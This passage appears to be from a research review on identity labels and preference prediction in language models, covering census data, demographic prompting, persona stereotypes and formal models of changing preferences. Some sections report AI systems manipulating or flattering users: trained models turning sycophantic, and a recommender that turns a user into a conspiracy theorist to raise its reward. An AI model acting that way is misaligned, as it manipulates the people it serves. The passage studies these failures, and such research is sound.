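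Redesigned questions are easier to detect because researchers can check what changed on the form or in the coding. About 25,000 people wrote in "Kashmiri" in each of the 2001 and 2011 British censuses. Officials counted them as Pakistani in 2001 but put them in residual "other" groups in 2011, so a person could give the same answer twice and still change category. In the United States, Anders and colleagues analysed the 2020 survey separately because its form and coding were new. Among the people they could link, forty times as many were counted as both Hispanic and multiracial in 2020 as in 2010, and about 80% of those counted this way in 2020 had previously been counted as Hispanic and White. This supports Starr and Pao's criticism of the 2020 census.

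Researchers can look for real change by checking whether a new label goes with other changes in a person's life. Hu and Denier estimated that 43% of people who had entered a same-sex relationship changed their reported identity, compared with 6% of those who had not. Muraleetharan and Saunders found that people who had moved between straight and LGB identities, in either direction, scored about 1.6 points higher on a 36-point scale of distress than people who had always said straight. People who had moved between straight and "prefer not to say" showed no clear difference from the always-straight group. If most of those who moved between straight and LGB identities had been straight people who once ticked the wrong box, their distress scores should have been similar to those of other straight people. But the result doesn't show that anyone's attractions changed, because a bisexual person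 who hid it by answering "straight" in one wave would also count as having moved.

A later wave also helps separate mistakes from real changes, because someone who ticked the wrong box will usually return to the old answer, while someone who has really changed is more likely to keep the new one. Most adults in the British studies had only two chances to answer, so their changes could not be checked this way.

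### When the answer stays the same

A coarse measure can make people's identities look more stable than they are. Some researchers infer sexual identity from the sex of a person's partner, and by that measure only 0.1% of Hu and Denier's respondents switched. But of the 212 people who called themselves bisexual in the first wave, 124 had a partner of a different sex, so these researchers would have counted them as straight. Similarly, nobody in the study moved between "White" and "non-White", although the census records show many people moving between narrower ethnic groups.

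Panel data also cannot show whether a category has kept its meaning. Suppose a woman ticks "bisexual" in 2012, when she takes it to mean equal attraction to men and women, and again in 2018, when she takes it to mean any attraction to both. The survey records no change. If her friend's understanding of the word shifted in the same way, but she ticked "straight" in 2012 and "bisexual" in 2018, the survey would record a change even if her attractions had stayed the same. Understanding Society does not ask about attraction, so its data cannot show whether a respondent's attractions changed or only her understanding of the word. Panels measure whether people stay in a category, and historians' questions about whether the category itself is stable need other evidence.

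### What a label stored once costs

If a company recorded the sexual identity of a million British users and never asked again, 66,000 of the stored answers would no longer match what users say after six years, at Hu and Denier's overall rate. The table breaks these down by group, using each group's size in the first wave and the share of it that changed.

| Stored answer | Users per million | Share that no longer matches | Mismatched answers |
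|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 943,300 | 3.3% | 31,100 |
| Gay or lesbian | 12,300 | 16.1% | 2,000 |
| Bisexual | 9,400 | 56.8% | 5,300 |
| Other | 8,400 | 85.4% | 7,200 |
| Prefer not to say | 26,700 | 72.9% | 19,500 |

The last column adds up to about 65,000, because Hu and Denier weighted the rates to represent the population but not the group sizes. More than half of the mismatches involve someone who declined to answer in one of the two waves. When a user goes from "heterosexual" to "prefer not to say", the old label may still be true. Fewer than 30,000 users moved from one stated identity to another, and some of those moves will be errors. If the company trusted its records, it would seldom be wrong about what a user stored as "heterosexual" would say now, but it would be wrong more than half the time about a user stored as "bisexual".

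Real records can be worse than this, because the label may not have come from the person. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) compared the race and ethnicity in 5.86 million American patients' health records with their census or survey answers. The health record had no entry for 19.3% of patients and a conflicting one for 8.0%, so about one in ten recorded labels disagreed with the patient's answer. Known causes of these conflicts include outdated categories and staff guessing a patient's race. The gaps and conflicts affected estimates of group differences for all 50 health outcomes studied. For Pacific Islanders, they changed the measured rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses by 24%.

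Asking everyone again would fix the company's records, but it would trouble about 934,000 users whose answers had not changed. About 70% of the 17,800 "bisexual" and "other" labels would be out of date, but asking only those users would miss the 31,100 mismatches among users stored as heterosexual. It would also mean repeatedly asking bisexual people, and almost nobody else, whether they were still sure.

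## Experiments on using identity labels to predict preferences

Even an accurate, up-to-date label can be a poor predictor of what someone wants. Researchers test this by telling a model which groups people belong to and checking whether it gets better at predicting their already known opinions. In most experiments, labels improve predictions about individuals only slightly, and sometimes they make them worse. Labels are more useful for predicting how a whole population will answer.

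### Labels compared with past ratings

Sorensen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their work on value profiles. A value profile is a short, plain-English description of what someone seems to care about, which a language model writes after reading some of that person's past ratings. For someone who rates how toxic chatbot replies are, the profile might include a high tolerance for offensive language.

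The experiments used six datasets, which covered political opinions in the United States and Britain, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies, moral judgements, and preferences between chatbot answers. A second model, the decoder, predicted how a person would rate something new. In one version it received no information about the person. In the others it received the person's demographic description, value profile or past ratings. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it could learn from real people how groups differ.

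They then measured usable information, which is how much the decoder's error falls when it has the extra facts:

usable information = average of −log P(rating | item) − average of −log P(rating | item, facts about the rater)

The decoder's error on each rating is −log₂ P, where P is the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so a decoder given no information about them has an average error of 1 bit. If 60% of women and 40% of men say yes, a decoder given each person's gender has an average error of 0.971 bits, so the label removes about 3% of the uncertainty. If the person's past ratings let the decoder predict the answer with 80% confidence, and it is right 80% of the time, the average error falls to 0.722 bits, a reduction nearly ten times as large.

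Past ratings gave the best predictions in the real data too. On the four larger datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Demographics mostly gave negligible gains, and they did worse than profiles on every dataset that included them except the American opinion survey. That exception is weaker evidence for identity labels than it appears, because most of the improvement there came from party affiliation, which is itself close to a political opinion.

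Still, the decoder generally predicted best when given both the profile and the demographics. A developer who drops labels may therefore lose some accuracy even when the system has a good record of someone's choices. The loss is probably largest for new users.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by their profiles instead of their demographics. On the American survey, this nearly recreated the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no demographic data. On the toxicity data, sorting people into two groups by profile kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than sorting them by country, the best of the demographic groupings. The four-group version cut across every demographic category and separated people by how easily offensive language bothered them.

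A profile is partly a guess, because several different values could explain the same ratings, and it can go out of date just as a label can. But a user can read and correct it. A profile is also based on the person's choices, so it could have reflected Lúcia's interest in a second bakery.

### Adding labels to a prompt

Training a decoder takes a lot of data. A method that needs less is to ask an existing model how a person of a certain age, race or religion would answer. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* with five small open models and five tasks, using every possible combination of the attributes in each dataset. For tasks with a rating scale, they measured agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

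The results depended heavily on the task. When the models judged how toxic a comment was, four of the five agreed best with raters when the prompt included one to three attributes. Mistral's score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. When the models judged politeness, four of the five did best with no attributes, and adding race cut Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252. Including every attribute never gave the best result on any task.

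Luck may explain part of the advantage of short descriptions. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the best combination they found for each number of attributes. The toxicity data had eight attributes, which make 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the sets of three had far more chances to score well by chance. The finding that labels often did not help is more reliable, because in those cases even the best combination did not outperform a prompt without labels.

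The researchers also checked whether the attributes that best explained differences between human raters were the ones that helped the models. None of the 25 correlations was statistically significant. One explanation they give is that labels fail when the groups within an attribute react to the same words in opposite ways, as women and men did in the sentiment data. A label ought to be most useful where groups differ most, so this explanation makes more sense if the models are inaccurate about how the groups differ.

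Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested that idea more directly. They had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the ratings that members of a group gave the same text. Comparing only averages would have hidden some differences. In one example, men and women gave a comment the same average score, but the men chose the middle of the scale while the women split between its ends.

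Without any label, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The effect of adding a label depended on the model's training. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, matched every group better when the prompt named it. In models further trained to follow instructions, such as chat assistants, labels improved the match with White raters and men but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. Labels also made these models less accurate for people with graduate degrees and more accurate for people with no education beyond high school, so the harm did not always fall on disadvantaged groups.

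Identity labels worsened predictions most for offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black rater worsened its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is like moving about 30% of the model's probability one step further from their ratings. The next table compares how each group's ratings differed from the average rater's with how far the group's label moved these models' ratings, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

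| Group | Real difference from the average offensiveness rating | Change in the models' rating after adding the label |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average rater did, but the models answered as if women took offence more easily. For Black raters, the models' answers shifted in the right direction, but by too much.

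A label can also improve a model's score for the wrong reason. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and most labels raised their ratings. The higher ratings were closer to those of Asian raters, even though Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average. A developer who saw only the closer match would conclude that the model had learned how Asian raters judge politeness.

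The two studies seem to disagree about race. Both used Reddit comments from the same collection for the offensiveness task, where Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that race was the only attribute that ever helped. But they scored agreement across all raters together, and several of their datasets have mostly White raters, so an improvement for White raters could have hidden a decline for Black raters.

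Both results are consistent with what Sorensen and colleagues found, because their decoder was trained on answers from real raters in each group. Without that training, a model has to rely on the associations it already has with words like "Black" or "woman". Each comparison also involved few people. Occhipinti and colleagues had about six ratings per text, so a group's reaction to one comment often came from a few people.

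### Why a label can work for a population and fail for a person

Suppose 80% of a town belongs to group A and 20% to group B, and 60% of A and 40% of B support a new bus lane. Anyone who knows these figures can work out exactly how much of the town supports it:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

But a system that assigns each resident the majority view of their group will be wrong about 40% of them. The estimate for the town already includes the people who disagree with their group. To predict one resident's view, the system needs information on whether that person is one of them, which the label doesn't provide.

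*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. But members of the same group often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

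Labels look more useful when the aim is to predict a population. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, developed a way to estimate how a country would answer a survey question without using any earlier answers:

1. A language model chooses which attributes matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
2. The system combines these into groups, using public statistics about the country, and drops unlikely combinations.
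3. The model writes several different viewpoints for each group.
4. A model predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer, and the system averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

The test used 28,763 pairs of a country and a question. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the new method's predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real answers than those of an earlier method, which used one distribution of answers for each broad community.

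Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Leaving out the demographic groups while keeping a variety of viewpoints generally made predictions worse, so the groups helped. But on the full survey, keeping the groups and writing only one viewpoint for each, as if their members all thought alike, hurt predictions more than leaving the groups out, with all four models they tested.

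Which attributes were worth including depended on the question. In a check with one model, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the error by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 on the wider survey. Of the changes tested on the health and environment questions, using the same attributes for every question hurt predictions most. A system that always or never uses a person's religion would mispredict some of these answers.

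Estimates for a country were slightly better when every group had equal weight than when larger groups had more. If the predictions for each group were accurate, giving larger groups more weight would have worked best. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, but could not say why. So the groups may help partly because they prompt the model to produce varied answers, and only partly because those answers match what real members think.

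For the groups Wu and colleagues could check against real survey responses, the average error was 0.267, compared with 0.211 for whole countries. Some of the gap may come from the small number of respondents in the smallest groups. One would also expect a gap if errors about different groups partly cancel out in the national total. A developer could reasonably use this method to estimate the range of views in a country before surveying it, but Wu and colleagues did not design it to predict what any one person thinks.

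The preferences of small groups are hard to predict, even when people chose to join them. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models descriptions of Reddit communities from a set of 6,919 and asked which of about four comments each community would prefer. The best model was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. GPT-4o was much better at identifying a community from its pattern of preferences (84% correct) than at picking the comment a community would prefer (39%).

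### How models respond to names, dialects and personas

A model may not use an identity cue in the way a researcher intends. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and also looked at whether models treated Black and White users differently. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with one kind of cue and less favourable answers with another. In about a third of cases, testing only one kind of cue would have shown a difference in a different direction from the majority of cues.

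The models often failed to connect the cue with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black 99% of the time if the prompt stated that the user was Black. When the cue was a name common among Black Americans, it did so between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. When the cue was earlier conversations with Black users, every model guessed that the user was Black less than 2% of the time.

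Cues changed the answers even when a model did not infer race from them. OLMo, a small open model, never predicted that a user was Black from a question in African American English, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. The prompt's reading level also predicted the answers in all nine combinations. So part of the apparent response to race is a response to wording, and deleting a race label from a user's record would not remove it.

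Explicit labels have a different problem, which is that models can respond to them with stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups, each a combination of race or ethnicity and gender. They counted words that appeared much more often for a group than for White or male personas. Descriptions of nonbinary people contained the most such words and varied the least, and those of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also scored badly. Descriptions of Black women often mentioned "resilience" and those of Asian women "heritage", while those of White men mentioned "beer" and "computer". Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the Hispanic descriptions were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group.

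Lutz and colleagues compared personas with other personas, not with real people, so these counts do not prove that the descriptions are false. A nonbinary person may well mention gender more often than a man does. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had already compared models' answers with those of real people from 16 identity groups. For some groups, the models sounded like outsiders imitating them. The models' answers also varied less than those of the groups' own members, which the researchers call flattening.

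They expected both problems because of how developers train language models. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so training mixes what outsiders write about a group with what its members write. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which favours a group's most common view over its range of views. Larger models will not necessarily solve this. Of the five models that Lutz and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was one of the worst at portraying groups, and the best was a version of OLMo with 7 billion.

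The same Llama model clearly flattened opinion on American survey questions, giving a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases. It often picked the answer that most of the group had chosen, but its predicted spread of opinion was further from the real one than random guessing. A system that used this model to represent Hispanic women would often get their majority view right but leave out nearly everyone who held a different view.

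Lutz and colleagues found fewer stereotypes when they signalled identity through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", or through a short interview in which the persona stated their race and gender. Names may reduce stereotypes partly because models do not always link them to the intended group. Given the surname Jeanbaptiste, which is associated with Black people in the United States, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview is more likely to be a real improvement because it states the group openly and also brought survey answers closer to those of real people.

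The groups a model serves worst also vary with the task. On the survey questions, the best model in this study was closest to the answers of Black Americans and furthest from those of White Americans. Occhipinti and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for judgements of offensive comments. To find out whether labels help Black users, a developer would have to test them on the task the system performs.

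### Training a model on a group's answers

Developers can avoid relying on a model's stereotypes by training it on what members of a group said. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income and marital status. They rewrote Pew survey questions as chat messages and trained four models to prefer replies that defended the group's most common answer over replies that defended a different one.

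Training on people's real answers made much more difference than naming their group in the prompt. On new questions where groups had different favourites, the original models picked a group's favourite answer 29% of the time. Naming the group raised this to 30%. Direct preference optimization, the more effective of two training methods, raised it to 41%, which is still less than half.

The same amount of training data helped some groups more than others. The original models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training widened the gap. They also matched men better than women, but training improved the match for women about three times as much, so the trained models matched women better. Zhao and colleagues point out that these differences alone do not show unfair treatment, because some groups' answers may differ more from the original model's or vary more within the group.

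The training also changed how the models behaved in conversations unrelated to the surveys. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used factual questions, and posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. They chose material that gave no clear sign of the user's identity, and the trained models had no identity label to use.

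In all four cases, models trained on Republicans' answers became less affirming towards the people who wrote the posts. Models trained on Democrats' answers became more affirming in three of the four, but they also became less willing to accept the writer's version of events. When a user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?", the models trained on Democrats' answers abandoned it less often than the original models had. Averaging all the measures would have hidden much of this. Nine of the 52 models trained with the more effective method looked unchanged on average, although at least one measure in each had moved by more than a standard deviation.

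"Sycophancy" may be the wrong word for some of these changes. A model trained on one party's views on family duty will respond differently to a family quarrel, even if its tendency to please users hasn't changed. Either way, training an assistant on a party's survey answers could change its advice about a sister's wedding. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may come from chance in the training. That is less likely for the Republican result, which was consistent across four separate base models.

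To get groups large enough to analyse, they also counted independents with the party they leaned towards, dropped those who leaned to neither, and left out anyone the survey did not record as male or female. Within each group, they treated every answer except the most common one as wrong, even if a large minority had given it. A model trained this way would learn that a view held by a minority of Republicans is a wrong answer for any Republican, including those who hold it.

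### Caste, hijra and models trained on old books

Most of these experiments use American categories. Some tests cover caste, but they mainly measure stereotypes. *Indian-BhED* (2023), an early dataset of this kind, contrasts Brahmins with Dalits and Hindus with Muslims. It uses pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group named, such as one that calls the "violent community" Muslim and one that calls it Buddhist. Researchers can check which version a model treats as more likely.

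*AMBEDKAR* (2025) later reported caste bias in much stronger models, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both favouring dominant castes such as Brahmins over Dalits. One test sentence was about riding a horse in a ritual, which some upper-caste people regard as a provocation when Dalits do it. A model filled the blank in the sentence with "Dalit", repeating the idea that their riding is a transgression.

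These tests can show that a model insults or overlooks Dalits, but they don't measure whether knowing that a user is Dalit would help a system predict what that user wants. To test that, researchers would need data on what people of different castes prefer, like the Pew survey data on American groups. India's new caste count will show how many people belong to each caste, but not what they prefer.

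Results from English may not carry over to other languages either. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) tested models in South Asian languages and found more bias in text about Hindus than in text about Muslims, the reverse of what earlier English-language studies had reported. The gap in bias between women and men was largest in to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, where women scored 0.307 and men 0.043. The study measured bias with its own word list, so the reversal may partly reflect which stereotypes the list contains. Still, a developer who corrects for stereotypes about Muslims in English can't assume that the same correction will work in Hindi.

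Tests on gender categories from outside the West seem to be scarcer still. None of the experiments above covers hijra, an established third gender in South Asia, or two-spirit people, a category used by some Indigenous North Americans. Nova and DeVito (2021), who studied hijra in Bangladesh for *Facebook Promotes More Harassment*, warn that people often mistake the category for a local version of the Western term "nonbinary". A system that made this mistake would mislabel hijra users and probably also apply to them the stereotypes that Lutz and colleagues found in descriptions of nonbinary people. Bangladesh's government counts about 10,000 hijra and a rights group about 100,000, so a general survey would include very few of them. Researchers would have to recruit them specifically, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did for other groups.

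Researchers could study categories from the past using models trained only on old texts. Such models exist, but their developers have mostly tested other things. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It writes less coherently than present-day models but reproduces the style of the period much better. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model about nine times larger on text from before its 1913 cutoff. They tested its knowledge of 2,344 historical events and checked whether it had any information from after the cutoff.

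*Chronologic* (2026) comes closer to the question of identity. It tests whether models can answer as a certain kind of writer from the past would, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s, with the right social perspective as well as the right facts and style. The paper cautions that surviving texts are a biased sample of how people behaved, and that a model of the texts may not be a model of the minds behind them.

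A simple next experiment would be to give Chariton's description of the perfumed man to a present-day model and to one trained on old books, and ask each whom he is likely to be courting. If the older model guessed a woman more often, that would suggest that the present-day model had learned from recent text to associate make-up with desire for men. But a 1913 cutoff is too late to exclude the modern category, because the word "homosexual" had been in print for more than forty years by then. A model of an earlier period would need to be trained on earlier texts, and there are fewer of those.

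## Formal models of learning values when people and categories change

The experiments suggest giving a group label some weight, but usually not much, when guessing about one person. Statisticians have a standard method for setting that weight and reducing it as the person makes more choices. The method works well while people stay the same. If a person changes, the system also needs a rule for which version of that person to serve, and every rule that researchers have compared has a serious flaw. If the categories change, the system must first translate what it learned under the old ones.

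### How much weight to give a group

Suppose members of a group choose option A over option B 70% of the time, and a system has to predict a new member's choices. With no other information about her, it starts with an estimate of 70%. She then picks A in only 8 of 20 choices. The system's new estimate depends on how much weight it gives the group's record, measured as a number of her own choices.

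A common way to express this is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) treats the new member as if she had already picked A a times and B b times. These imaginary choices are the prior, the system's belief before it sees any real ones. After k picks of A in n real choices, the estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

| Prior | Imaginary choices | Estimate at the start | Estimate after 8 picks of A in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
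| Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.70 | 15 / 30 = 0.50 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 100 | 0.70 | 78 / 120 = 0.65 |

The system now estimates that she is equally likely to pick A or B under the weak prior, but under the strong prior it still expects her to pick A about two-thirds of the time, although she has picked B more often. If she keeps picking A 40% of the time, the estimate under the strong prior will fall to 0.50 after 200 choices, compared with 20 under the weak prior.

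The two priors have the same average for the group but differ in how much its members vary. Under Beta(70, 30), about 95% of members pick A between 61% and 79% of the time. Under Beta(7, 3), the range is 40% to 93%. A strong prior is therefore right only for a group whose members are nearly alike, unlike the groups that Ali and colleagues studied.

A strong prior helps when the system has seen very little. A member who picks A 70% of the time has a 9% chance of picking B in both of her first two choices. From those two choices alone, the system would estimate that she never picks A. The weak prior keeps the estimate at 0.58, and the strong one keeps it at 0.69, close to her true rate of 0.70. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) points out that before a user has chosen anything, the system's estimate of that user's preferences comes entirely from the prior.

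Treating identity as a stable fact amounts to using a strong prior that never weakens. The harm is greatest when the group has changed. If its members now pick A only 40% of the time, a system still using Beta(70, 30) will start every new member at 70% and need hundreds of choices from each of them to get close to the truth. A system could instead let the prior fade by multiplying both numbers by 0.8 each year. After ten years, Beta(70, 30) would shrink to about Beta(7.5, 3.2), so a new member's own choices would soon outweigh it. The starting estimate would still be 70%, however, and the system would need recent choices from other members to correct it.

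### Group priors in working systems

Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, used priors of this kind in a quiz app at a German university. Their system grouped students from earlier years by how they had answered. It used each new student's registration data to estimate the probability that they belonged to each group, then set Beta priors for how well they would do on each type of question. The researchers fixed the number of imaginary choices in advance, so having more data on a group didn't make its prior stronger. Once a student had answered ten questions, the system also began to revise their membership probabilities.

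In a 25-day trial with 713 registered participants, students who used this system improved more than students who got random questions. The trial compared the whole system with random choice, so it did not measure how much the group priors contributed. The design is still a useful contrast with a stored label, because a student's group can change and so can the predictions attached to each group. The number of groups stays fixed because the researchers chose it before anyone enrolled.

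A starting guess about a user need not involve identity. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a tutor that learned its starting guess only from which answers earlier users had preferred. Compared with showing teaching styles at random, it narrowed the gap between the answers shown and the best available ones by 44% to 48%. The students were language models playing roles, and their tastes stayed fixed throughout the session, so the result needs repeating with real people. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also asks users questions. It learns from a population which preferences tend to go together, so one answer from a new user also improves its guesses about things it hasn't asked.

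Developers can set the strength of a Beta prior and check it later, but in many newer systems they can do neither. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), every method that estimates individuals' preferences from sparse records pulls each person's estimate towards some shared pattern. In the pre-trained models it examines, nobody can inspect that pattern or check which way the model is pulling a particular customer's estimate. A chat assistant that reacts to a user's first name probably also has a group prior whose strength its developers never chose.

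### Which version of a person to serve

A Beta prior can track changes in a person's preferences, at least slowly. It doesn't determine whether the system should serve the old preferences or the new ones, or what the system should do if it caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model for studying both problems.

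The starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an AI system that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

In a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, it can. The model adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person might be in, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how they judge what the system does, including their beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

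T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world.

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob (not the Bob in the dating app example) conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing at −100 and being left alone at 10. The showings would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each one at 100 and being left alone at −100. Each version of Bob thinks the other's preferred policy is terrible, even for the times when he would be that other version.

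#### Serving present preferences

One natural rule is to score each step by what the person wants at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because the first step changes what he wants and the later steps are scored by his new preferences. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

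The example is extreme, but the researchers prove a more general result for people with two possible cognitive states, where the system can cause a permanent change from one to the other. If the changed person would yield a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable fix, because a short-sighted system will serve clickbait that increases reward now but loses the user's trust later.

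#### Serving initial preferences

Holding a system to the preferences it first learns from someone seems safer, but the system may then keep pursuing preferences the person no longer has. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The approach works for natural Bob, since the system leaves him alone. But if the system first learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he somehow recovers, it will try to make him a conspiracy theorist again, because it still scores everything by what he wanted on the first day.

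Retraining the system on fresh answers may not let Bob change, because by then the system will have kept him as he was, and he will say he wants to stay that way. This is a serious problem for the dated record, which relies on asking people again. Their new answers are good evidence of what they want now, but do little to show that they formed those wants without the system's influence.

A system that holds to people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him.

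### Eight rules and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, including two of their own. Each gives a different answer about whose judgement should count.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Pays for any persuasion that works by then |
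| Initial reward | The person at the start | Reward lock-in, or a miserable later self |
| Natural shifts | Whoever the person would have become without the system | Cannot aim for anything better than that path |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if the system leaves the natural path unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
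| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule, "Pareto-unambiguous desirability", is the most cautious about harm. A policy passes only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone.

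So all eight rules either risk influence that people would object to or restrict the system too much. The researchers compare the usual way of training chat assistants to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its faults can score well. The examples are tiny, and the model assumes that the system knows every version of the person and how each one arises. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption makes the result more worrying, since real systems would have to choose among the same rules while knowing much less.

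### A self-understanding that changes at forty

None of these examples is about identity, so the following example applies the model to a case its inventors don't discuss. Rafael, an invented user, tells his assistant at twenty-five that he is straight and asks it never to show him anything about gay life. At forty, he comes to think of himself as gay, wants to read about gay life, and wishes he had been able to all along.

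Under initial reward, the assistant would keep the filter on permanently, and if it noticed Rafael wondering, it would have a reason to change the subject. Real-time reward would serve his earlier wishes and then his later ones, but it would also give the assistant an incentive to influence whether and when he changed, depending on which wishes were easier to satisfy. Natural shifts would require the assistant to guess how he would have changed if he had never had an assistant. If he had lived in a town where nobody mentioned the subject, he might not have changed, and the assistant would then follow his earlier wishes for the rest of his life.

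ParetoUD gives the oddest result. Without an assistant there would be no filter, and the older Rafael would have preferred that. The assistant would therefore have to refuse the younger Rafael's request about his own reading, for the sake of an older self he might never become.

The model cannot establish that the older Rafael has understood something about himself and is therefore right. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who lies tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet most people would approve of the nudge and not of the conspiracy theories. The numbers for Rafael could likewise describe a gay man whose assistant had talked him into believing he was straight. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to know how the change came about,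 for instance whether the assistant hid things from the user or pressed them when they wanted to stop.

### Proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. In their view, systems that talk to people for years will change them anyway, so designers should set limits on how. They describe preferences as having four layers, from passing wants and practical goals up to identity and values, and propose five constraints:

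- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set these layers against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve, at the end, of how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the system may move someone's preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone, and only so fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
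- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The last two would help Rafael. An assistant that kept his options open would check on the filter from time to time, and one that protected his beliefs could not tell him that attraction to men was an illness. Inner coherence might hurt him, because someone revising his idea of himself may spend a year or two in conflict with his earlier commitments. A system that counted this conflict as a harm would have a reason to prevent it.

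Kanwal and Tran call their formal model a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open how to measure a change in someone's identity, how large the limits should be, and which path to compare the change with. They also concede that comparing with no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences come from discrimination. Under their proposal, designers would still be choosing between versions of a person when they set the limits.

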